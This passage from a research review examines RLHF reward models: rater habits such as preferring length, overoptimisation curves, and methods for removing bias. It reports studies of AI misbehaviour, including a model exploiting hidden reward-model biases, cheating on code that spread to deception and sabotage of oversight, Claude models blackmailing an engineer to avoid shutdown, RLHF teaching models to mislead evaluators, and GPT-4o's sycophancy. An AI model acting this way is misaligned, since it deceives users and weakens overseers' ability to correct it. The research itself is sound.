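Here w is the direction the model followed before, v_c is the direction the constitution activates, and λ is 1/β, so a weaker drift penalty means a larger change. In the simplest case, a small amount of training makes the model safer exactly when v_c points at least partly the same way as v*, the direction of true values.

In Young's example, v* is (1, 0), w is (0.1, 0.995) and v_c is (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305). When this direction is scaled to length 1, its component along v* is 0.63, up from 0.1 for w. The relevant knowledge was in the model from the start, and the model now uses more of it.

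The same mathematics applies if v_c stands for raters' approval. Suppose the 0.31 is raters' preference for longer answers. Training still improves the model, because approval and values mostly agree. But as λ grows, the new direction approaches v_c rather than v*, so the preference for length never goes away. Better behaviour therefore cannot show that training has selected a concept of values rather than approval. Young acknowledges that the direction a constitution brings out is not guaranteed to reflect true values rather than a proxy.

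Young also notes that the theory fails for qualities that have a best amount, such as assertiveness or level of detail, because no single direction means "better". Raters' preferences for length and confidence involve these same qualities. The paper contains no new experiments, but it explains some earlier findings, including that even base models have a direction for refusing harmful requests.

Other work tests whether a model's values share an internal structure. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) derives directions from conflicts between some pairs of values, then combines them into a direction for a pair left out of training. The combined directions shifted models' answers. They worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, and less reliably for conflicts between two protective values.

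In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. They then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict to measure how each model's support for 66 values had changed. When a model's internal representations of two values were similar, training on one tended to strengthen the other. The best measures of internal similarity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the observed effects, compared with 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions.

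The internal map of values was also much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is some of the best direct evidence that different learners form similar concepts of values, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, although the four models come from only two families. The 0.05 is less comforting, because it means that a developer who guesses from a list of values which ones will go together in a model will do little better than chance.

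In half of these experiments, Liu and colleagues trained on pairs of answers from public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but they selected pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the chosen value better. The results therefore show what happens when a developer already knows which value to teach, not which concept a model would have learned from the raters' own choices.

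### A model that learned what its scorer likes

The clearest evidence for a learned concept of approval comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents that described invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents.

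The model also showed habits that training had never rewarded, which it would have had no reason to do if it had learned only the rewarded ones. It seems to have formed a general concept of what reward models score highly and acted on it.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to pursue a scorer's approval, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers gave the model written descriptions of the scorer's preferences and then deliberately rewarded it for using them. The scorer was a reward model with made-up preferences, and people's preferences may be harder to summarise. But ordinary pretraining text already describes many of raters' real habits, so a model may not need special documents to learn about them. A test closer to ordinary training would train a model on people's comparisons and then give it a way to impress raters that training had never rewarded.

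Reward models provide weaker evidence. The five that Fein and colleagues tested sometimes favored a user's wrong answer even on questions they could otherwise rank correctly, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain these errors. The researchers class this tendency among the biases whose internal signal lies along the same direction as the reward, which makes it resistant to simple corrections. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded for learning what pleases the user. But a reward model only gives scores, so the finding does not show what goals a policy would develop.

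Wang and colleagues trained a model on real programming problems where it could earn rewards by cheating, and it learned to do so. It did not become malicious, scoring 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it did become more deceptive in other settings and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Learning to cheat a scorer may therefore change how a model behaves elsewhere. The scorer here was an automatic check on code, and nobody knows whether learning to flatter human raters has a similar effect.

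### How far good training carries over

If training on ratings had selected a concept of human values, the model should also behave well in situations unlike those in training. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely on ordinary chat, mostly with standard RLHF. But it found that when researchers gave the models tools and a fictional ethical dilemma, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

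In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened because the chat training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. The model behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The blackmail fits neither side of the dispute very well, since most people don't value blackmail and raters would hardly approve of it. A model could act on people's values in one setting, on raters' approval in another, and on something from its pretraining in a third.

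They then compared ways of fixing the problem in Claude Sonnet 4:

| Training data | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 3% with 29 million tokens, about 1% with 85 million |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% with 3 million tokens |

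An AI judge had selected the good answers for the similar dilemmas. When Kutasov and colleagues instead used the preference model from Claude's RLHF training, the results were even worse. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

Training on dilemmas that resembled the test lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on the test but did not improve the model on broader audits. Training on advice to users, which resembled the test much less, did improve it on those audits. The researchers think this worked because it taught ethical reasoning. When they skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the rate rose to 19%.

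This is discouraging for preference comparisons, which usually lack the reasons that seem to have helped most here. But the experiment didn't compare human ratings with and without reasons. Claude wrote the advice, and the standard came from the written constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the values the models were meant to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. This lends some support to Tyre's view that what a model learns first can shape what it learns later. It also suggests that one model might learn about values from a set of ratings while another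 learns about raters. Li and colleagues did not test that contrast, though, and chose their documents to set out particular values.

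## Does a small rater habit matter under strong optimisation?

Raters' habits can shape a policy's answers even if the policy does not pursue approval as a goal. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, which disproportionately include answers that score better than they should. A scoring error that hardly matters across ordinary answers can therefore matter a good deal among selected ones. How much it matters depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a developer trains a policy, or selects among its outputs, to raise the score.

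### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model has learned this rule from its raters:

score = value + 0.5 × length

Length is measured in hundreds of words above or below the average. Longer answers are easy to find and better ones are scarce, so we assume that length and value are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 160 words for length and only 0.6 points for value. The table shows how answers chosen by score differ, on average, from a random answer. The last column also accounts for a loss to readers that the score ignores. This loss is 0.1 × length², or 0.1 points for an answer 100 words from the average and 0.9 points for one 300 words from it.

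| Candidates | Score | Value | Extra words | Value minus the cost of unusual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.55 | 197 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.90 | 321 | 0.01 |

Without that drawback, the habit is wasteful but harmless. Length accounts for 64% of the gain in score, yet the chosen answer keeps getting better. With it, the best of 10 answers is still better than a random one, but the best of 100 is hardly better.

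The result depends on both how much raters like the feature and how much the feature can vary. If the weight on length were 0.1 instead of 0.5, length would account for only about 7% of the gain. If lengths then varied five times as much, length's share would return to 64%.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every answer by the same amount does no damage, however strong the optimisation, because only differences between scores matter. An error causes trouble when it correlates with something that optimisation can increase.

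### Length as the early test case

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how much of the gain from RLHF could come from answer length. They trained Llama-7B models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers from WebGPT, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogues called RLCD. They then grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin, where length could explain almost none of the rise.

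On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when comparing answers of similar length. Training had lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, so only a few length bins held answers from both before and after training. But the figure was still only 15% in a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, where the lengths overlapped more. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack Exchange.

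Raters in the WebGPT data favoured longer answers only slightly, preferring the longer one in 55.7% of pairs. Yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, and the policy learned to write answers more than twice as long.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way beat the supervised fine-tuned model it started from in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The length-only and ordinary RLHF figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange.

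AI models judged these contests and may also favour long answers, but length alone does not explain their choices. On WebGPT, the policy rewarded for length averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add length by being more descriptive.

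Later work confirms that RLHF inflates length, but also shows that a model can improve without longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training of Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, doubled its average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training with an adjusted reward left the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least comparable to the standard method's. The reward evidently depended on much more than length, and the model trained the standard way padded its answers because padding also raised the reward.

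### The overoptimisation curve

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens with reward models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its scores gold. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies.

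The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly errors offset that improvement. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β). Taking the best of 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2 and taking the best of 100 gives about 1.9, so optimisation pressure grows slowly with the number of candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

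Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, which surprised the researchers, though they tried only two sizes. In their setup, a drift penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy produces answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy eventually writes answers so long that more length no longer makes them better. The values in the last column of the table above fall for the same reason.

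The curve also appears with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove it, so length cannot be the only feature involved. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with rubrics. When a policy trained on medical questions was tested on a different medical benchmark, its gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

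Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. Raising K far beyond log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Data help slowly, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The predicted dependence on M closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people.

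This substitution limits what we can learn about rater habits from the curves. Gao and colleagues treat the labels as the truth, so any habit in the labels would count towards the gold score. They acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. If a proxy copied its raters perfectly, including their habits, the gold score would never fall, even if the answers were getting worse.

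### Rare answers with enormous scores

How far optimisation can go wrong depends partly on how common very large errors are. Extreme values are almost negligible on a bell curve because they are so rare, but they matter in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, even though they are still rare.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a drift penalty does not guarantee a good outcome when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a million is useless but scores 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points. Its divergence from the starting model is about 0.08, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is less than 0.01 points. The policy keeps almost all of the 10-point gain without becoming more useful.

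They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty improves the policy's answers without limit. The length example without the extra downside meets these conditions.

Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores, but using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 points, at a divergence of more than 13. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially.

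The catastrophic case therefore has little support in current reward models, but the reassuring theorem does not quite apply to them either. It assumes that error and value are independent, whereas padding raises the score and lowers the value. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and shows that the outcome also depends on how the error is related to the goal. In the length example where padding does extra harm, the gain disappears even without heavy tails.

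### When people approve of worse answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the output of optimised models. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the second model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how people check code. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge each program.

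After RLHF, people accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs as correct, but the share that was actually correct hardly rose. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

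Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being correct. Wen and colleagues told them that these limits were deliberate, because human evaluators also work with incomplete information, but the original paper does not mention the limits.

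Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, but supplied the full passages and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward while becoming less correct. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other settings, and the text had been cut in only about a third of the programming problems.

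The original experiment still shows that optimising against a scorer that cannot check the facts can produce answers that mislead people. Lang and colleagues predicted something close to this for raters who see only part of what happened. But the experiment is poor evidence that RLHF has this effect when the scorer has the information it needs.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together "weakened the influence of our primary reward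 signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no separate results for each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Users who rate their own conversations may also be easier to flatter than hired raters. Chandna and colleagues draw this distinction, doubting the experiment by Wen and colleagues but accepting that optimising for users' feedback has encouraged misleading behaviour in real products.

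### Random noise and systematic error

Optimists point out that neural networks tolerate very bad labels. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is the most common. On this view, biased ratings should make a reward model slightly worse but not dangerous.

Training on preference data is similarly tolerant of random error. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, performance still followed the same law, though slightly less closely.

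The argument fails because the length habit can violate its condition about the most common label. If a third of all labels are flipped at random, an answer that raters would have chosen 82% of the time still wins 61% of its comparisons. But when answer A is better by 0.4 and answer B is 200 words longer, raters with the length habit choose B 65% of the time. The most common label is then wrong, and more data increase the reward model's confidence in it.

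In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth objects to the word "bias" because it suggests ratings that are nearly right but a little off. He agrees that a score that is slightly off everywhere would be fine. This is easy to prove for single answers: if every possible answer's score is within 0.1 of its value, the highest-scoring answer is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. Wentworth worries that ratings are far off in some regions and that optimisation leads to those regions.

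*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If we draw two different answers from this model, the score ranks them correctly about 92% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.81. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because the exploit is then among the candidates 87% of the time and always scores highest.

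Tyre replies that milder errors matter too. When he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, he drifted towards lighter books, although the measure was not wildly wrong about any particular book. The length example supports him, since even the harmless version of the habit accounted for 64% of the gain in score. But Tyre accepts that the dangerous errors are the large ones.

In tasks with many steps, a seemingly small error in the reward function can lead to disastrous behaviour. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an agent that can earn a large reward, say 100, only by passing through a state with a reward of −1. A slightly mistaken reward function gives that state a reward of 5, because it leads somewhere good. If the large reward is rare enough, the agent maximises the mistaken reward by staying in that state forever, which is the worst thing it could do. Van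 Roy sees the same mistake in an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's choices between clips. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stopped at the top. People had presumably preferred clips that showed progress, and the agent learned to value the progress itself.

There is clear evidence that rating errors are systematic, which is enough to defeat the argument from label noise. There is also evidence that reward models can be far off in regions that optimisation reaches, since gold scores fall there. There is less evidence that raters themselves are far off in the regions that today's training reaches. Besides GPT-4o, one example is a robot hand, mentioned by Gao and colleagues, that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. People could recognise both failures.

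Developers can limit the damage by stopping optimisation near the point where quality peaks, but to find that point they need a measure of quality that does not share the raters' habits. With GPT-4o, users' approval was part of both the reward and the test that the update passed.

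## Can rater habits be removed?

Stopping optimisation early limits the damage from a habit but leaves the habit in the reward model. Researchers have tried to remove habits at every stage, from choosing which answers raters see to adjusting the scores of a finished reward model. Most of these methods reduce the bias they target, but it is less clear whether they produce better models, because someone has to choose the target and suppressing one feature can push a policy towards another.

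### Collecting better comparisons

A developer can show raters the same pair twice and drop the pair if they change their minds, or let them answer "unsure". Either step would remove many near-random choices but leave consistent habits in place.

Keeping only the raters who pick the same answer twice doesn't reduce the influence of length relative to quality. Suppose raters choose by Δv + 0.5 × Δl, where Δv is the difference in quality and Δl is the difference in length in hundreds of words. If answer A is better by 0.4 and answer B is 200 words longer, they pick B 65% of the time. If each rater's two choices are independent, B wins about 77% of the comparisons left after filtering, because the filter doubles the weights on both quality and length. An "unsure" option can lose judgments of quality that the developer badly needs, because these raters are least sure when one answer is better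 by a full point and the other is 200 words longer.

Controlling the answers works better. If both answers in every pair are equally long, raters' preference for length cannot affect the labels. Movva and colleagues point out that their method can find how answers differ from the answers alone, so a developer can check the pairs before paying anyone to judge them. But pairs are hard to control fully. In Community Alignment, the prompt for diverse values left some differences in layout and added irrelevant advice about sustainability.

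Matched pairs may also leave the reward model without information about how raters judge length, but it still has to score answers of different lengths. Its scores may then depend on the base model's associations, as may have happened with bold type in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Changing the labels

A developer can reverse some of the comparisons in an existing dataset. Movva and colleagues did this with LMArena votes in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. They ranked the pairs by how strongly they showed this contrast, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 8.9% with the original votes and 46.2% after 1,000 swaps. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics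 and instruction following, did not change detectably.

This is a large gain for little work, although the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Many of the voters presumably wanted the answers they chose, so their votes were not mistakes, but the researchers overruled them because the requests were harmful. A developer has good reason to do that, but the resulting labels reflect the developer's values.

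The same swaps changed the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

When raters sincerely disagree, a developer can preserve the disagreement. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight on prose versus lists for individual annotators in Community Alignment, using up to 16 conversations from each, and kept the other weights the same for everyone. This improved predictions of the same people's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the researchers deliberately personalised only layout. Personalising political features might improve predictions more, but it risks giving each user an echo chamber.

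### Training against a habit

Counterfactual data augmentation adds comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, such as heavy jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, then paired the rewrite with the original chosen answer, which remained the preferred one. They mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

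Averaged over five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The average hides two features that got worse:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
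| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The new pairs always weaken the model's preference for the feature. That helped with vagueness and jargon, which the models had overrated. But their preference for lists had already been about as strong as people's, and their preference for agreeable answers slightly weaker, so the same training moved them further from people's preferences. The researchers could tell which repairs had done this only because they had asked people to judge pairs that differed mainly in one feature.

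### Correcting the scores afterwards

Retraining is unnecessary if a developer can estimate a bias and subtract it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score has two parts:

score = quality + bias(length)

They estimate the bias by averaging the scores of many answers of similar length, using a regression that gives more weight to the nearest lengths. Suppose answers of about 1,000 characters score 2.2 on average and answers of about 2,000 characters score 3.0. If a 2,000-character answer scores 3.1 and a 1,000-character answer scores 2.5, the longer one leads by 0.6 points, but length alone predicts a lead of 0.8. Subtracting the predicted lead puts the shorter answer ahead by 0.2.

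The calculation takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the best version raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. In one of four setups, this raised a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened its average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. Simply deducting 0.001 points per character achieved most of that gain, with a win rate of 50.0%. The benchmark also discounts length when computing win rates, so the test partly relies on the same assumption as the correction.

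The regression assumes that quality does not depend on length. If longer answers are better on average, it attributes their advantage to bias and subtracts it. Huang and colleagues therefore offer a constant that controls how much of the estimated effect to remove. In the example where people value length at 0.2 per hundred words and bias adds a further 0.3, the developer should remove 60% of the effect, but cannot work out that figure from the scores.

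A poor correction for a rater habit can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Bu and colleagues, who tested two ways of making a reward model ignore length. One balances the data so that longer answers no longer win more often. The other splits the model into a length part and a quality part, then discards the length part. Both reduced the correlation between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

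Balancing also made the policy worse. After training with the balanced reward model, its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. An AI judge preferred this policy in 25% of comparisons and the one trained with the uncorrected reward model in 45%. Bu and colleagues' own method instead learns from the prompt how much length should count. Its policy beat the uncorrected one by 37% to 28%, with somewhat shorter answers. This suggests that some of the preference for length is worth keeping, although each result comes from a single training run.

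### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead of its score. To find the direction that represents length, they give the model long and short correct solutions to the same mathematics problems and subtract the average internal state for the short ones from that for the long ones. They then remove the part of each new answer's state that lies along this direction:

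corrected state = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here h is the original state, p is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is usually 1, which removes that part completely. The rest of the reward model then computes the score as before.

The method reduced the models' biases about length, whether they favoured long answers or penalised them. It also reduced the penalty for hesitation and, in three of the five models, the effect of answer position. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers applied all the corrections together. After the correction for hesitation, every model behaved roughly as a developer would want, still preferring plain answers to hesitant ones on questions it had ranked correctly but preferring hesitant answers on questions it had got wrong.

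Removing too much of a direction can destroy useful information. In one test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the level the reward model preferred correlated with whether it had picked the correct answer. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at a removal strength of α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. The right strength therefore depends on the model, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

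The correction did not fix sycophancy, because it could not make a reward model agree less with users' wrong suggestions without making it agree less with their correct ones or causing some other loss. Fein and colleagues also classify reward models' preference for the style of particular language models as resistant to correction, since that style is hard to separate from the content of the answers.

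### When one bias replaces another

A fix can remove the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call reward bias substitution. Features of answers tend to occur together, so removing the reward for one changes how much the policy gains from others.

Suppose a score includes 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence, with both features measured in standard deviations. Hedging takes words, so suppose that longer answers from the starting model tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.6. If the features are normally distributed and the drift penalty has β = 1, these two terms raise the policy's average confidence by:

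0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations

The reward for length was holding confidence down, so removing it raises confidence by 0.5 standard deviations, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. This happens only because length and confidence are correlated. Similarly, if longer answers are also better on average, the reward for length was raising quality, and removing it loses that gain.

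To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times, then asked the models multiple-choice factual questions from MMLU and open ones from TriviaQA.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
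| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. A developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no problem. Before this training, the model scored 56% on open questions with a stated confidence of 81%, so reinforcement learning without the penalty did not cause similar harm.

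The loss of accuracy is better established than its explanation. The loss is large, though the 95% interval for the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Confidence rose by only four points, and the researchers did not test directly whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the change. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The explanation is still plausible, because other reward models score confident answers higher and a length penalty discourages hedging words.

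Sycophancy could be another substitute. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour telling people they were right. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

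### Why the usual tests miss it

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the policy later produces different ones. In the example above, length and confidence might be uncorrelated in the test set but have a correlation of −0.6 in the policy's own answers. Developers could not then predict from the test that confidence would rise.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and test answers, but different starting policies. After optimisation, the policy improves in two cases and gets worse in the other two. In one case of each pair, it also drifts towards a second unwanted feature. No measurement on the test answers can distinguish the four cases, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof assumes that the test answers are distributed differently from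 the starting policy's answers, as is usual for reward-model benchmarks.

They also found the problem in published repairs. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt and had each of five reward models pick the best. Huang and colleagues' correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. The correlation within prompts matters more because best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt.

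The effect on the chosen answers was small and mixed. Two reward models picked worse answers than before and two picked better ones, with win rates within two percentage points of 50%. On mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The correction by Fein and colleagues improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models, but the fifth won only 46.2% of comparisons with its uncorrected version. Three of the five researchers who ran this comparison had helped design the Fein correction, and the team ran the other method at its default settings.

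Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on such repairs. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, sometimes only in the new tests. Twelve reported better policies without adequately checking whether other features had drifted, and 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on policy quality. None provided enough evidence to rule out substitution. Researchers have seldom looked for substitution, so the survey does not show that it is common.

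To address this, they propose optimising a policy against the repaired reward model, preferably from at least two starting models, and measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the policy's outputs. They prove that this is enough to distinguish the outcomes if the testers can measure true quality and have a complete list of unwanted features. In practice, a clean result rules out drift only in the listed features.

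### Deciding what counts as an artifact

Every repair here begins with a decision that some feature should count for less. Lamparth and colleagues observe that anyone who targets a feature has already judged it spurious. Movva and colleagues decided that responses that comply with harmful requests should lose comparisons, and Huang and colleagues assumed that length carries no information about quality. Researchers have to make these decisions themselves because the comparisons do not separate raters' values from their biases.

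Fein and colleagues state their decisions openly. They allow a reward model to respond to length, as long as extra words don't make it prefer a wrong answer to a right one. They want it to rank plain correct answers first, followed by hesitant correct ones, hesitant wrong ones and plain wrong ones. Few people would object to either standard, and both are easy to apply to school mathematics, where anyone can check the answer. But no comparable standard exists for other rater habits, such as whether advice about a divorce should come as a list.

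Researchers still have to decide how much of the length effect to subtract, even when they have a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues' correction did best on RewardBench when the constant was about 1.4, which means subtracting 40% more than the whole estimated effect of length. That setting suits the benchmark's labels, but people chose those labels too, and they may have favoured short answers for their own reasons.

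Human judgements of counterfactual pairs are a better guide, and they support a fairly strong case against padding and needless jargon. But people preferred the list in most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, so a developer who trains against lists is overriding a preference that raters would probably stand by. That may be the right decision, for example because lists work badly for some questions, but the developer needs a reason other than the raters' choices.

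### Written principles and AI raters

Written principles let people read and dispute this decision. A developer can tell raters or an AI judge to ignore length, instead of relying on a later correction, and can revise the instruction if it works badly. This is better than leaving thousands of raters to apply unrecorded standards, but it shifts authority from raters to the people who write the principles, including authority over matters of taste. For instance, NVIDIA's instruction to prefer helpful lists and tables made a common rater habit company policy.

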